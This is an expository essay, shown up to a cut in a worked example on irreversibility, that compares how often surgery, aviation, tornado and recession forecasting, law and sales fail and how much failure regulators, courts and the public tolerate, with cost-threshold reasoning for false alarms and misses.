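# What sets the error rate society tolerates in a profession, and what it implies for AI

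## What a tolerated error rate is and how it can be observed

A tolerated error rate is how often a profession can fail before it faces sanctions, new rules or loss of permission to practise. These limits vary enormously between professions. Most tornado warnings are false alarms, more than a third of patients admitted to hospital for surgery suffer some harm from their care, and airlines have about one fatal accident in several million flights. Forecasters still issue warnings and surgeons still operate, but a single airliner crash can set off an international inquiry. Regulators now have to decide how often AI systems that do some of this work may fail.

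The tolerated error rate can differ greatly from the actual rate. Airlines may crash less often than the public would accept, while a hospital may harm patients more often than the public would accept if it knew. A comparison between professions depends first on what counts as a failure and what the failures are divided by, and then on where one looks for the tolerated limit.

### Error, harm and negligence

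Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for professional error because hospital researchers have spent decades counting things that go wrong. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* uses the US Institute of Medicine's definition of an error as a failure to carry out a plan as intended or the use of a plan that was wrong for the purpose. Errors include doing the wrong thing (commission) and failing to do the right thing (omission). An adverse event is harm to a patient that comes from care rather than from the illness, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The equivalent in other professions is an adverse outcome, a bad result of the work. Negligence is a legal category for work that falls below the standard of care, the level of skill that the law requires.

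Errors and harm often occur separately. If a surgeon orders the wrong dose and a nurse catches it, the surgeon has made an error but harmed nobody. Most medical errors cause no injury, according to Florida State University's *Patient Safety Definitions*. Patients can also be harmed when nobody has made an error. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* gives the example of a patient who bleeds after an operation with impeccable technique. A patient may also react badly to a suitable drug when nobody could have known of the allergy.

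The Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated how often medical injuries involve error or negligence. From a review of medical records, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that 2,671,863 discharges from New York hospitals in 1984 included 98,609 adverse events (3.7%), of which 27,179 (1.0% of discharges) involved negligence. In the second part of the study, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) identified errors in management behind 58% of the adverse events and attributed nearly half of these to negligence. So in every hundred adverse events, the reviewers found no error in about 42, an error short of negligence in about 30, and negligence in about 28. Neither the 3.7% nor the 1.0% is an error rate, though either might be reported as one, because both count only injuries and leave out mistakes that hurt no one.

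How broadly a study defines harm matters as much. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Summary of "The Safety of Inpatient Health Care"* reports an adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. That is about six times the 3.7% from 1984, but a good part of the gap probably comes from differences in counting. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guideline for reporting such research, explain that the Harvard method counts an injury only if it leads to death, disability or a longer stay, which excludes minor but common harms. The Global Trigger Tool, a later method in which reviewers search records for clues to harm, requires only that the harm needed some intervention, but it leaves out omissions. A failure to give antibiotics to a patient with sepsis would likely count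 under the Harvard method but not under the tool. The tool also limits reviewers to 20 minutes a record, and longer reviews often find more events.

The share of errors judged preventable depends just as much on the definition. In *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024), the source of the surgical figure above, nurses and physicians reviewed the records of 1,009 patients at 11 US hospitals and found adverse events in 38.0%. They rated 59.5% of the events as potentially preventable, but the share falls to 20.7% without those they rated only "possibly" preventable.

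*Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2006) describes a trial in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched the same control work and sorted errors into the same categories. The two groups noted different errors, with very little overlap, and the controllers doing the work could explain that some of the "errors" were deliberate strategies for problems the observers had not seen. Dekker concludes that there is nothing inherently true about an error, which goes further than the trial does, since anyone would recognise an operation on the wrong leg as an error. But the trial is a good reason to compare professions by their outcomes where possible, and to distrust tallies of errors that had no consequences.

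### What to divide by

Suppose a short-haul airline has one fatal accident in a million flights, each an hour long, and a long-haul airline has one in 500,000 flights, each eight hours long. The long-haul airline is twice as dangerous per flight but four times safer per hour in the air, with one accident in four million hours against one in a million. A passenger making one journey will care about the risk per flight, while someone who spends a career in the cabin has more reason to care about the risk per hour.

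Comparisons of error rates between professions can give very different answers depending on the unit. Dekker's title comes from a deliberately ridiculous calculation. He divided an upper estimate of 98,000 deaths a year from medical error among 700,000 US doctors, which gives one death for every seven doctors. The country's 80 million gun owners cause about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or one for every 53,000 owners, so by this measure doctors are about 7,500 times deadlier. The ratio falls to about 60 if the unit is a decision rather than a person. This assumes, for illustration, that a doctor makes ten potentially fatal decisions a day on 250 days a year and that an owner handles a gun 20 times a year. Doctors then cause one death in about 18,000 decisions, and owners cause one in about a million handlings. Neither ratio accounts for the patients whom doctors saved.

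The rate also depends on whether a study counts patients who had adverse events or the events themselves. Of the 1,009 surgical patients, 38% had at least one adverse event, but there were 593 events in total, or 59 per hundred patients. Studies also count events per 1,000 days in hospital, so Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to state which measure they use.

### Where to look for the limit

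Regulators and professional bodies sometimes set a written limit on errors. The clearest example is the "never event", a serious, preventable incident that a health service believes should not happen at all, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. But a written limit may be an aspiration rather than the rate actually tolerated. Ken Kizer, a former head of the US National Quality Forum, introduced the term "never event" in 2001 for particularly shocking mistakes. The forum's list has since grown to include serious events that are only *usually* preventable, so a nominal limit of zero now covers some events that nobody expects to eliminate.

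The legal standard of care that courts apply doesn't specify how often a professional may err. A judge or jury compares one professional's conduct in one case with what the law expects of a competent colleague. A surgeon who loses one patient in fifty may never fall below that standard, while another with an excellent record may fall below it once. The standard also depends on ordinary practice. One definition that Griffey and colleagues collect equates accepted practice with the performance expected of the average practitioner, and a standard defined that way will shift with the profession's actual error rate.

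Sanctions actually imposed, such as damages, suspensions and grounded aircraft, come closest to the definition of a tolerated rate. But a failure is sanctioned only if somebody notices it, connects it with a professional and complains. An unpunished failure may therefore be one that society tolerates or one that nobody discovered. Telling these apart requires data on both injuries and complaints for the same people. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) provides such data by matching the records of 31,429 patients from the Harvard study with malpractice claims across New York State.

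Another method is to ask people what error rate they would accept. Their answers can cover cases that have never come before a court or a regulator, but respondents can easily demand near-perfect safety because they don't have to pay for it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that laypeople use the word "risk" for more than the expected number of deaths, so a view on acceptable risk does not translate directly into an acceptable death rate.

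Revealed preference, one of two formal methods built on this kind of evidence, infers a tolerance from the risks a society lives with. The engineer Chauncey Starr used it in 1969 to ask how safe a technology has to be. He gathered data on the risks and benefits of established industries and activities, assumed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance between them by trial and error, and read the acceptable trade-off from the figures. The method's strength is that it draws on what people do, but its assumption of an optimum is weak, because a risk can persist when people do not know about it or cannot change it.

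Under a weaker assumption, the same data only set bounds on the tolerated rate. It is at least as high as any widely known failure rate that brings no sanctions, and lower than any rate that does. These bounds may be far apart. If a profession has hardly ever failed, its record gives very little idea of how much failure society would accept.

Expressed preference is the tolerance people state when asked. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) was the first study of this type, and it offered an alternative to Starr's by using questionnaires instead of historical data. In such studies, people judge how risky each of many activities is now, how risky it ought to be and how strictly regulators should control it. They also rate its benefits and qualities such as dread, voluntariness and controllability, and researchers identify which ratings are associated with a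 demand for less risk. Researchers can use the method for a technology that has no track record. When its results disagree with revealed preference, the cause is hard to identify, because institutions may have failed to deliver the safety people want, or people may have asked for safety they would not pay for.

### Why a high error rate can be the right one

Many professional decisions can go wrong in two ways, by acting when there was no need and by failing to act when there was. At a given level of skill, making fewer mistakes of one kind means making more of the other, and a single error rate doesn't show which balance was chosen.

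Let *p* be the probability that the feared event is coming. A needless action costs *C*, a missed one costs *L*, and a correct decision costs nothing. Someone who acts pays *C* only if the event does not come, an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Someone who waits pays *L* only if it does come, an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

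With *C* = 1 and *L* = 9 the threshold is 1/10, so it is better to act on anything more than 10% likely. Take a hundred cases in which the probability is 20%. Acting every time produces 80 needless actions, for a total harm of 80. Waiting every time produces only 20 mistakes, but each does 9 units of harm, for a total of 180. Acting every time is therefore wrong four times as often but does less than half the harm. Minimizing the total number of mistakes instead amounts to setting *C* equal to *L*, which puts the threshold at 50%.

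Correct decisions usually have costs too. In the general rule given in *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a text on automated classification, *C* becomes the extra cost of acting needlessly over rightly doing nothing, and *L* the extra cost of missing a case over catching it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one 15, an unneeded intervention 5, and leaving a healthy person alone 0. The extra costs are then 5 and 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. For patients right at that threshold, these costs justify intervening on sixteen healthy people for each sick one.

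Weather forecasters use a version in which the protective action costs the same whether or not the event comes, so the threshold is *C*/*L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600, so the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. (A false alarm costs $60 and a miss costs $540 more than a successful rescue, and 60/(60 + 540) gives the same 10%.) His false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a wolf, could then rationally be as high as 90%, though it would normally be lower because he would also shout when he was much surer.

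The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the model by assuming that a larger share of people respond when the threshold for issuing a warning is higher. In their simplest case, with cheap precautions and every forecast probability equally common, the best threshold rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. That case is artificial, and when severe events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%. Still, the best error rate depends partly on the public's patience with false alarms.

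The formula leaves open how *C* and *L* get their values and whose losses count towards them. Five explanations of the differences between professions give different answers. If the explanation is reversibility, society is strictest where nobody can undo the harm or compensate for it. If it is attributability, strictness depends on how easily people can trace a bad outcome to a particular error by a particular person or firm. The psychometric studies support a third explanation, visibility and dread, in which failures that frighten people and make the news lead to new rules while less noticeable failures continue. A more political explanation is that organised interests, such as professional bodies and manufacturers, move the limit to suit themselves. Or the limit may follow what practitioners can achieve at a cost society will accept, which is roughly the balance that Starr assumed society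 finds by trial and error.

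## How often five professions fail and what failure rate is allowed

Of the five professions, only aviation and tornado forecasting have numerical targets for failure, and nobody loses a licence when an agency misses its target. Surgeons and lawyers answer mainly to a legal standard applied case by case. Nobody has measured how often the sales profession as a whole fails, partly because people disagree about what a failure is.

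### Surgery

Surgery does the most measured harm of the five, though much of it happens outside the operating room. In *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings*, 38.0% of patients had an adverse event, including minor harms, and 15.9% had a major one. The reviewers called an event major if it caused serious harm that needed substantial treatment or a long recovery, threatened the patient's life or killed the patient. The researchers drew their patients at random from 64,121 adults who entered the hospitals for surgery in 2018. The 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, at 32.6% to 43.4% for any event and 12.7% to 19.0% for a major one.

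Only about half of the 593 events (49.3%) came from the surgical procedures. Drugs accounted for 26.6% and infections for 12.4%, with most of the rest arising from general patient care. Almost half of the events happened on ordinary wards and about a quarter in operating rooms. The reviewers linked senior physicians to 89.5% of the events and nurses to 58.9%, since several people often contributed to the same event. The 38% is therefore a failure rate for surgical admissions, not for surgeons. The reviewers thought 123 of the events were definitely or probably preventable, about 12 for every hundred patients, which is a better measure of avoidable failure.

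No regulator in the US or England sets a maximum for any of these rates. England's national clinical audits come closest, by comparing hospitals with one another. They treat a hospital as an outlier if its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, is more than three standard deviations above the expected rate. Suppose 2% of patients usually die after some operation and a hospital performs it 400 times. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or 0.7 percentage points, so the hospital becomes an outlier only when its death rate exceeds 4.1%, about twice the norm. If every hospital got worse together, the limit would rise too, and none would become an outlier.

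The official limit for never events is zero. NHS England (2026), which runs England's public health service, received reports of 403 incidents between April 2025 and March 2026 that appeared to meet its definition. Wrong-site surgery made up 166 of them, though few resembled amputating the wrong leg. These included 38 anaesthetic nerve blocks in the wrong place, 30 other misplaced injections, 22 mistakes over which skin lesion to remove or sample, and 17 procedures meant for a different patient. In one case a surgeon removed an organ or other structure that was meant to be kept. Staff also left objects inside 121 patients and fitted the wrong implant in 50 cases. The total also includes three falls from windows.

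NHS England gives these counts without the total number of operations, which is needed to calculate a rate. If hospitals performed ten million procedures in the year, a round number chosen only for illustration, wrong-site surgery would have happened about once in 60,000 procedures. The true frequency could be higher, because hospitals report the incidents themselves. The counts are also provisional, since local investigations can add or remove cases.

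A never event seldom threatens a hospital's permission to operate. Until 2018, the NHS bodies that pay for care could withhold payment after one. In 2008, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain avoidable injuries. In 2024, NHS England opened a consultation on whether its never events framework still improves safety, and since September 2025 it has been exploring replacements.

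The legal standard applies to the surgeon's conduct. Under the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. American courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish the standard of care. A patient must also prove that the lapse caused the injury. The usual sanction is damages, which an insurer or the health service pays. Doctors rarely lose their licences. US state medical boards discipline roughly 3,000 of about a million licensed physicians each year, across all specialities and types of misconduct.

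### Aviation

Airlines count their failures more completely than any of the other professions. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight of them killed a total of 394 people on board. Two crashes, Air India 171 with 241 deaths and PSA Airlines 5342 with 64, caused more than three-quarters of those deaths. One year is therefore a poor measure of safety. The five-year average is steadier, and it fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025.

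IATA's definition of an accident includes any event on a commercial flight by a large enough aircraft that kills someone or does structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA hasn't raised the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so less severe damage now counts as an accident. The overall accident rate has therefore probably improved more since then than it appears to have.

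The tolerated accident rate for airlines also varies. Carriers registered in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, and those in North Asia had 0.16. Airlines outside IATA had about four times the rate of its members, 3.09 against 0.72. Governments still license carriers whose accident rates would be unacceptable elsewhere. IATA's stated goal of zero accidents and zero deaths is an aspiration, like the goal of zero never events.

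The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, has more specific goals. *Aviation Safety*, the government's page for one of them, gives a target of fewer than 4.4 airline deaths per 100 million people on board by September 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) keeps the figure of 4.4 for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 but gives the unit as "per million persons on board", which must be a mistake. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) equated an earlier target of 4.9 per 100 million with 42 deaths, which implies about 860 million people on board a year. With that many people, a target of 4.4 per 100 million allows up to about 38 deaths a year on US airlines, while 4.4 per million would allow about 3,800.

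The airline target has tightened by about 40% since fiscal 2012, when the FAA's *Portfolio of Goals* allowed 7.6 deaths per 100 million people. A single accident can now break it. Even with a billion people on board in a year, the target allows only 44 deaths, and 64 people died on the PSA flight that collided with an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. The FAA responded with a sanction in the form of a new rule, which restricted helicopter traffic near the airport. The accident itself prompted the rule, and no one needed to consult the target.

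Private flying is far more dangerous, and the same agency allows far more deaths from it. "General aviation" covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, from home-built aeroplanes and balloons to business jets. The FAA's target for fiscal 2026 was 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, down from 0.92, in line with its effort with the industry to cut the rate by about 1% a year. According to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety* (2025), the actual rate varied between 0.68 and 0.95 from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2024. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.52 for fiscal 2026, as of late August. The target is 75% above that estimate, so it puts little pressure on pilots.

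The airline target is in deaths per person per flight, and the target for private flying is in fatal accidents per aircraft per hour. Converting both to deaths per person-hour takes three steps.

- *Deaths per accident.* In fiscal 2024, 195 fatal accidents in private flying killed 337 people, or 1.73 per accident. At that ratio, the target of 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours allows 15.7 deaths per million aircraft hours.
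- *People on board.* With an average of two people in a private aircraft, which is an assumption, a million aircraft hours are two million person-hours. The target then allows 7.9 deaths per million person-hours.
- *Length of an airline flight.* If an airline flight lasts two hours on average, also an assumption, 100 million people on board spend 200 million hours in the air. The target of 4.4 deaths then comes to 0.022 per million person-hours.

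| | Published rate | Deaths per million person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Private flying, US target, fiscal 2026 | 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.9 |
| Private flying, US actual, fiscal 2024 | 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 5.9 |
| Private flying, US estimate, fiscal 2026 to 24 August | 0.52 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 4.5 |
| Airlines, US target, fiscal 2026 | 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board | 0.022 |
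| Airlines, US actual, fiscal 2024 | 0 deaths | 0 |
| Airlines, worldwide, 2021 to 2025 | fatality risk of 0.12 per million flights | 0.06 |

The private target allows about 360 times as many deaths per person-hour as the airline target. The ratio falls to about 180 if private aircraft carry three people and airline flights last an hour and a half, and rises to about 510 if they carry 1.75 people and flights last two and a half hours, but no plausible assumption closes the gap. The worldwide figure in the table uses IATA's "fatality risk", a count of fatal accidents weighted by the share of people on board who died. This measure gives a small turboprop the same weight as a large jet, so it probably overstates the danger to the average passenger.

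The law is also stricter for airlines than for private pilots. A federal statute requires the FAA to consider the duty of airlines to provide service with "the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes an airline liable for up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death without any proof of fault, and for more unless the airline shows that it was not negligent. Aircraft makers must also show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. A private pilot, in contrast, must follow the flying rules and avoid careless or reckless operation. Regulators can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots and airlines and ground a type of aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

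### Forecasting

The US National Weather Service's published goals for tornado warnings are to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' notice on average and keep the false alarm ratio at 71% or less. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, checked the results for the inspector general of the Commerce Department, the weather service's parent. The weather service met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years to fiscal 2022, but it did not meet the detection goal or the lead-time goal in any year after fiscal 2011.

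The weather service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director (Graham, 2026), so about 2,140 could have been false alarms without exceeding the 71% goal for false alarms. The service also misses many tornadoes. In three of the years when its goal was to detect 72% of them, it detected only 57%, 58% and 61%, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a public dataset from NOAA, the agency that runs the service. In other years since 2008, the detection goal has ranged from 67% to 76%.

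All three measures depend on how they are calculated. Forecasters divide each tornado's path into one-minute segments, and the detection rate is the average share of segments that a warning covered, so a tornado with a warning for half its life counts as half detected. Weak tornadoes dominate the average because, of about 1,400 tornadoes a year, roughly 1,170 fall in the two weakest of six classes and only 44 in the strongest three. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has met its lead-time goal for the strongest three classes since 2008.

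The weather service publicly defines lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado, but since fiscal 2008 it has averaged the notice given to every segment of the tornado's path. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The lead time was zero by the public definition, but the official figure was 2.65 minutes because places further along the path got some notice. Across all tornadoes since 2017, the official method made the reported lead time 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer.

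Detection and false alarms also rise and fall together when forecasters change how sure they must be before they issue a warning. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Harold Brooks and James Correia studied warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found that the largest change came in 2012, a year after a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Detection, lead time and the false alarm ratio all fell that year, when the weather service shortened its standard warning and appeared to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. In 2005, by contrast, NOAA had reported that emergency managers and journalists found extra false alarms "tolerable" in return for better detection and longer notice.

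The trade-off does not fully explain why performance varies among the 122 local forecast offices. It varies even between offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and Bewley and colleagues could not find the cause. Training, experience and staffing may all contribute. If so, some offices could reduce both kinds of error at once.

The false alarm ratio also depends on what counts as a warning. Canada's forecasters often add a sentence to severe thunderstorm warnings saying that such storms can produce tornadoes. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* found this sentence in 1,660 severe thunderstorm warnings in 2022, 43% of the total. Tornadoes occur far less often than that, so counting these warnings as tornado warnings would make the false alarm ratio much higher.

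Forecasters who miss a tornado face almost no legal risk. The US government can be sued for negligence in many areas, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of lobstermen who drowned in a storm off Massachusetts argued that the weather service had failed to repair a broken buoy. They won at trial but lost on appeal, because the court held that the government was free to decide how much to spend on the quality of its forecasts. Poor results usually lead to an audit instead. Bewley and colleagues' evaluation led to six recommendations, and the agency accepted five in full and one in part.

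Economic forecasters have no official targets, and their record on recessions is far worse than the weather service's on tornadoes. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared private forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with what happened. Of the 153 recession years, the average forecast pointed to a recession in only five by April of the year before, a miss rate of 97%. The average is a hard test, because forecasters who each see a 20% chance of recession will publish a forecast of slower growth. Even so, the error is large, and it matters because employers and governments need notice to prepare.

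Economists also predict recessions that don't happen. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a US recession within a year at 63% on average, but the economy kept growing. Anyone can call themselves an economist without a licence, and no law sets a standard for an honest growth forecast. The main penalty for a wrong forecast is a loss of reputation, which forecasters can limit by predicting what most others predict.

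### Law

The overall error rate of lawyers and courts is unknown, because nobody knows the right answer in most cases. The best estimate covers the most serious error, sentencing an innocent person to death. *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien, Chen Hu and Edward Kennedy, 2014) estimates that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the US are innocent.

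The researchers began with all 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. That share underestimates how many were innocent, because most prisoners eventually leave death row for a life sentence, and lawyers and courts then look much less hard for mistakes in their cases. The researchers therefore asked what share would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution.

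The estimate comes from survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. For example, if there are 1,000 people on death row, courts might exonerate 10 in the first decade. Another 490 then move to life sentences, and courts exonerate 10 of the remaining 500 in the second decade. A simple count gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. But the chance of exoneration for those still on death row was 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second, so the chance over both is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. With the real data, this method gave 4.1% after 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. That is about 307 of the 7,482 people in the data, and courts had exonerated 117.

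The estimate assumes that people who left death row were at least as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues thought they were probably more likely to be, because doubts about guilt are one reason courts and governors reduce sentences. That would make 4.1% too low. Some of the exonerated may have been guilty, which would make it too high, but the researchers judged that there were fewer of them than innocent people whom nobody had identified. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary crimes, where most defendants plead guilty and few people look at the case again.

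Criminal courts have no numerical target. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges generally refuse to attach a probability to the phrase. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A court that always followed this rule would still convict some innocent people, and their share of convictions could approach 9% if every case were just above the threshold. An error rate of 4.1% is therefore compatible with Blackstone's principle, though the figure would shock many people who quote him.

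A wrongful conviction can come from a lying witness, a police officer, a prosecutor or a jury as well as from a poor defence. The US Supreme Court set the standard for defence lawyers in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders, and his lawyer did not look for character witnesses or ask for a psychiatric examination before the sentencing hearing. The Court held that a defendant who challenges his lawyer's work must prove that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. Courts must strongly presume that the work was reasonable. The defendant must also prove a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors. Washington lost, and Florida executed him two months later.

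Because a defendant must show that the result would have been different, a lawyer can perform badly without any legal consequence if a judge thinks the defendant would have lost anyway. Judges can be wrong about this. Emily West (2010), of the Innocence Project, which works to overturn convictions, studied the first 255 people in the US cleared by DNA evidence. Of these, 54 had claimed that their lawyers were ineffective, and courts had rejected the claim in 81% of those cases. When a claim succeeds, the defendant usually gets a new trial or sentencing hearing, and the lawyer often gets no penalty.

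Clients can also sue for malpractice. They must show that the lawyer lacked ordinary professional skill and that they would otherwise have won or done better, which means arguing the original case again within the malpractice suit. Many states also require a convicted client to overturn the conviction before suing the defence lawyer. No national rate of malpractice exists. Only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to carry insurance, and the American Bar Association's periodic studies sort claims by type of work and type of mistake but don't count the cases that lawyers handled. Fewer than 3,000 of the country's roughly 1.3 million lawyers, or about 0.2%, receive public discipline each year. This rate is a poor guide to how often lawyers err, because dishonesty and neglect lead to discipline much more often than a single bad judgement does.

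### Sales

A salesperson can fail by losing a sale, making a misleading claim or selling something unsuitable. A lost sale hurts only the seller and the employer, so no regulator counts lost sales, and the sanction is a smaller commission or dismissal. Lost sales are routine, and a seller who loses 80% of them may still be the best in the office. Misleading claims and unsuitable sales harm the customer, and a seller responsible for them can still succeed by the employer's measure.

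The law tolerates a good deal of exaggeration. Under the puffery rule, a seller is not liable for vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was opinion when it stood alone. It became misleading beside advertisements that compared the two firms' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. A specific promise can be binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the makers of a remedy offered £100 to anyone who used it and still caught flu. They argued that the offer was a "mere puff", but they had also advertised that they had put £1,000 in the bank to show they were serious, and the English Court of Appeal made them pay.

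Buyers of financial products have more protection, because they often can't judge quality even after the purchase. A broker who recommends an investment must have reason to think that it suits the customer. These rules produce records that are the nearest thing to an error rate in sales. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined about 1.2 million US advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty. About half of the advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them found work in the industry again within a year. The share of unsuitable sales remains unknown, because the 7% counts advisers rather than sales and many customers never notice a bad recommendation.

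The data on payment protection insurance (PPI), Britain's largest mis-selling scandal, have the same gap. PPI was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold it to people who could never claim, such as the self-employed and the retired, and let some borrowers believe they had to buy it to get a loan. The financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimates that firms sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. The banks challenged the rules on complaints in court in 2011 and lost. When the regulator closed the scheme to new complaints in August 2019, the total bill was expected to exceed £38 billion.

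That is about £600 for every policy, including those that nobody complained about. The share of sales that were improper can't be calculated from this figure, since some customers with good claims never made one, and others received money because their bank had hidden a large commission. The sanctions fell on firms, and Lloyds alone was fined £117 million in 2015 for mishandling PPI complaints, in addition to compensation. Banks had by then sold the product for two decades, so either society had tolerated a very high rate of bad sales or, more probably, few people outside the banks had known how common they were.

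### The five professions compared

The official targets are poor guides to the tolerated error rate. Private pilots do far better than their target, and the weather service has missed two of its three targets for more than a decade without losing its authority to issue warnings. Actual failures only put bounds on the tolerated rate. Americans evidently tolerate false alarms in about 70% of tornado warnings and no warning for about 40% of tornadoes, since both figures are public. For US airlines, one crash that killed 64 people on board was enough to bring new rules. The 38% figure for surgery shows less about tolerance because few patients are likely to know it.

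The table cannot be used to rank the professions because its units differ by row. A surgical admission lasts days and exposes a sick person to many decisions, while a flight exposes a healthy person to a few hours of risk.

| Profession | Actual rate and what it is divided by | Official target | Legal standard | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 38.0% of surgical admissions with an adverse event, 15.9% with a major one (11 US hospitals, 2018); 403 never events in England in 2025–26, no denominator | None for adverse events; zero never events | Care that a competent specialist would give | Damages, paid by an insurer or the health service |
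| Aviation: airlines | One fatal accident per 5.6 million flights (worldwide, 2021–2025) | Zero (IATA); 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board (US, fiscal 2026) | Highest possible degree of safety; liability without fault on international flights up to a limit | Damages, new rules, grounding |
| Aviation: private flying | 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours (US, fiscal 2024) | 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours (US, fiscal 2026) | Compliance with flying rules; no careless or reckless operation | Suspension or loss of the pilot's certificate |
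| Forecasting: tornadoes | False alarms in about 70% of warnings; about 40% of tornadoes missed, averaged over their paths (US) | At most 71% false alarms, at least 72% detected, at least 13 minutes' notice | None in practice, because of government immunity | Audit and criticism |
| Forecasting: recessions | 148 of 153 recession years missed the previous April (63 countries, 1992–2014) | None | None | Loss of reputation |
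| Law | At least 4.1% of people sentenced to death innocent (US, 1973–2004); no rate for lawyers' errors | None | Proof beyond reasonable doubt; for counsel, reasonable work, with relief only if errors probably mattered | New trial; damages or discipline for a few lawyers |
| Sales | 7% of US financial advisers with a misconduct record (2005–2015); no rate per sale | None | No misleading statements of fact; suitable advice for financial products | Refunds and fines for firms; dismissal |

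## The view that irreversible harm is tolerated least

Perhaps society is stricter with airlines than with salespeople because it tolerates permanent harm least. British banks refunded customers for bad insurance policies many years after selling them, but an airline cannot compensate the people killed in a crash.

The weak form of this view is that death is worse than losing money, which nobody disputes. The strong form is that permanence makes an error worse, beyond the harm it does, because it removes the chance to discover the mistake and correct it. If two errors did equal damage at the time, the one that can't be undone would then face the stricter limit. The high false alarm ratio for tornado warnings fits this view, since a family that shelters needlessly in the basement can come back upstairs, but one that gets no warning may die.

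### The value of waiting

The economic argument comes from research on preserving wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about permanent environmental damage generally justifies some restriction on the activity that causes it. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it for ten years and then decide again. Farming is worth 50 a decade. The forest is worth 30 in the first decade. In the second it is worth 150 if one of its plants yields a useful drug, which has a 30% chance, and only 10 if none does. Botanists will know the answer by the end of the first decade. The government has three options:

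- *Clear the forest now.* This is worth 50 + 50 = 100.
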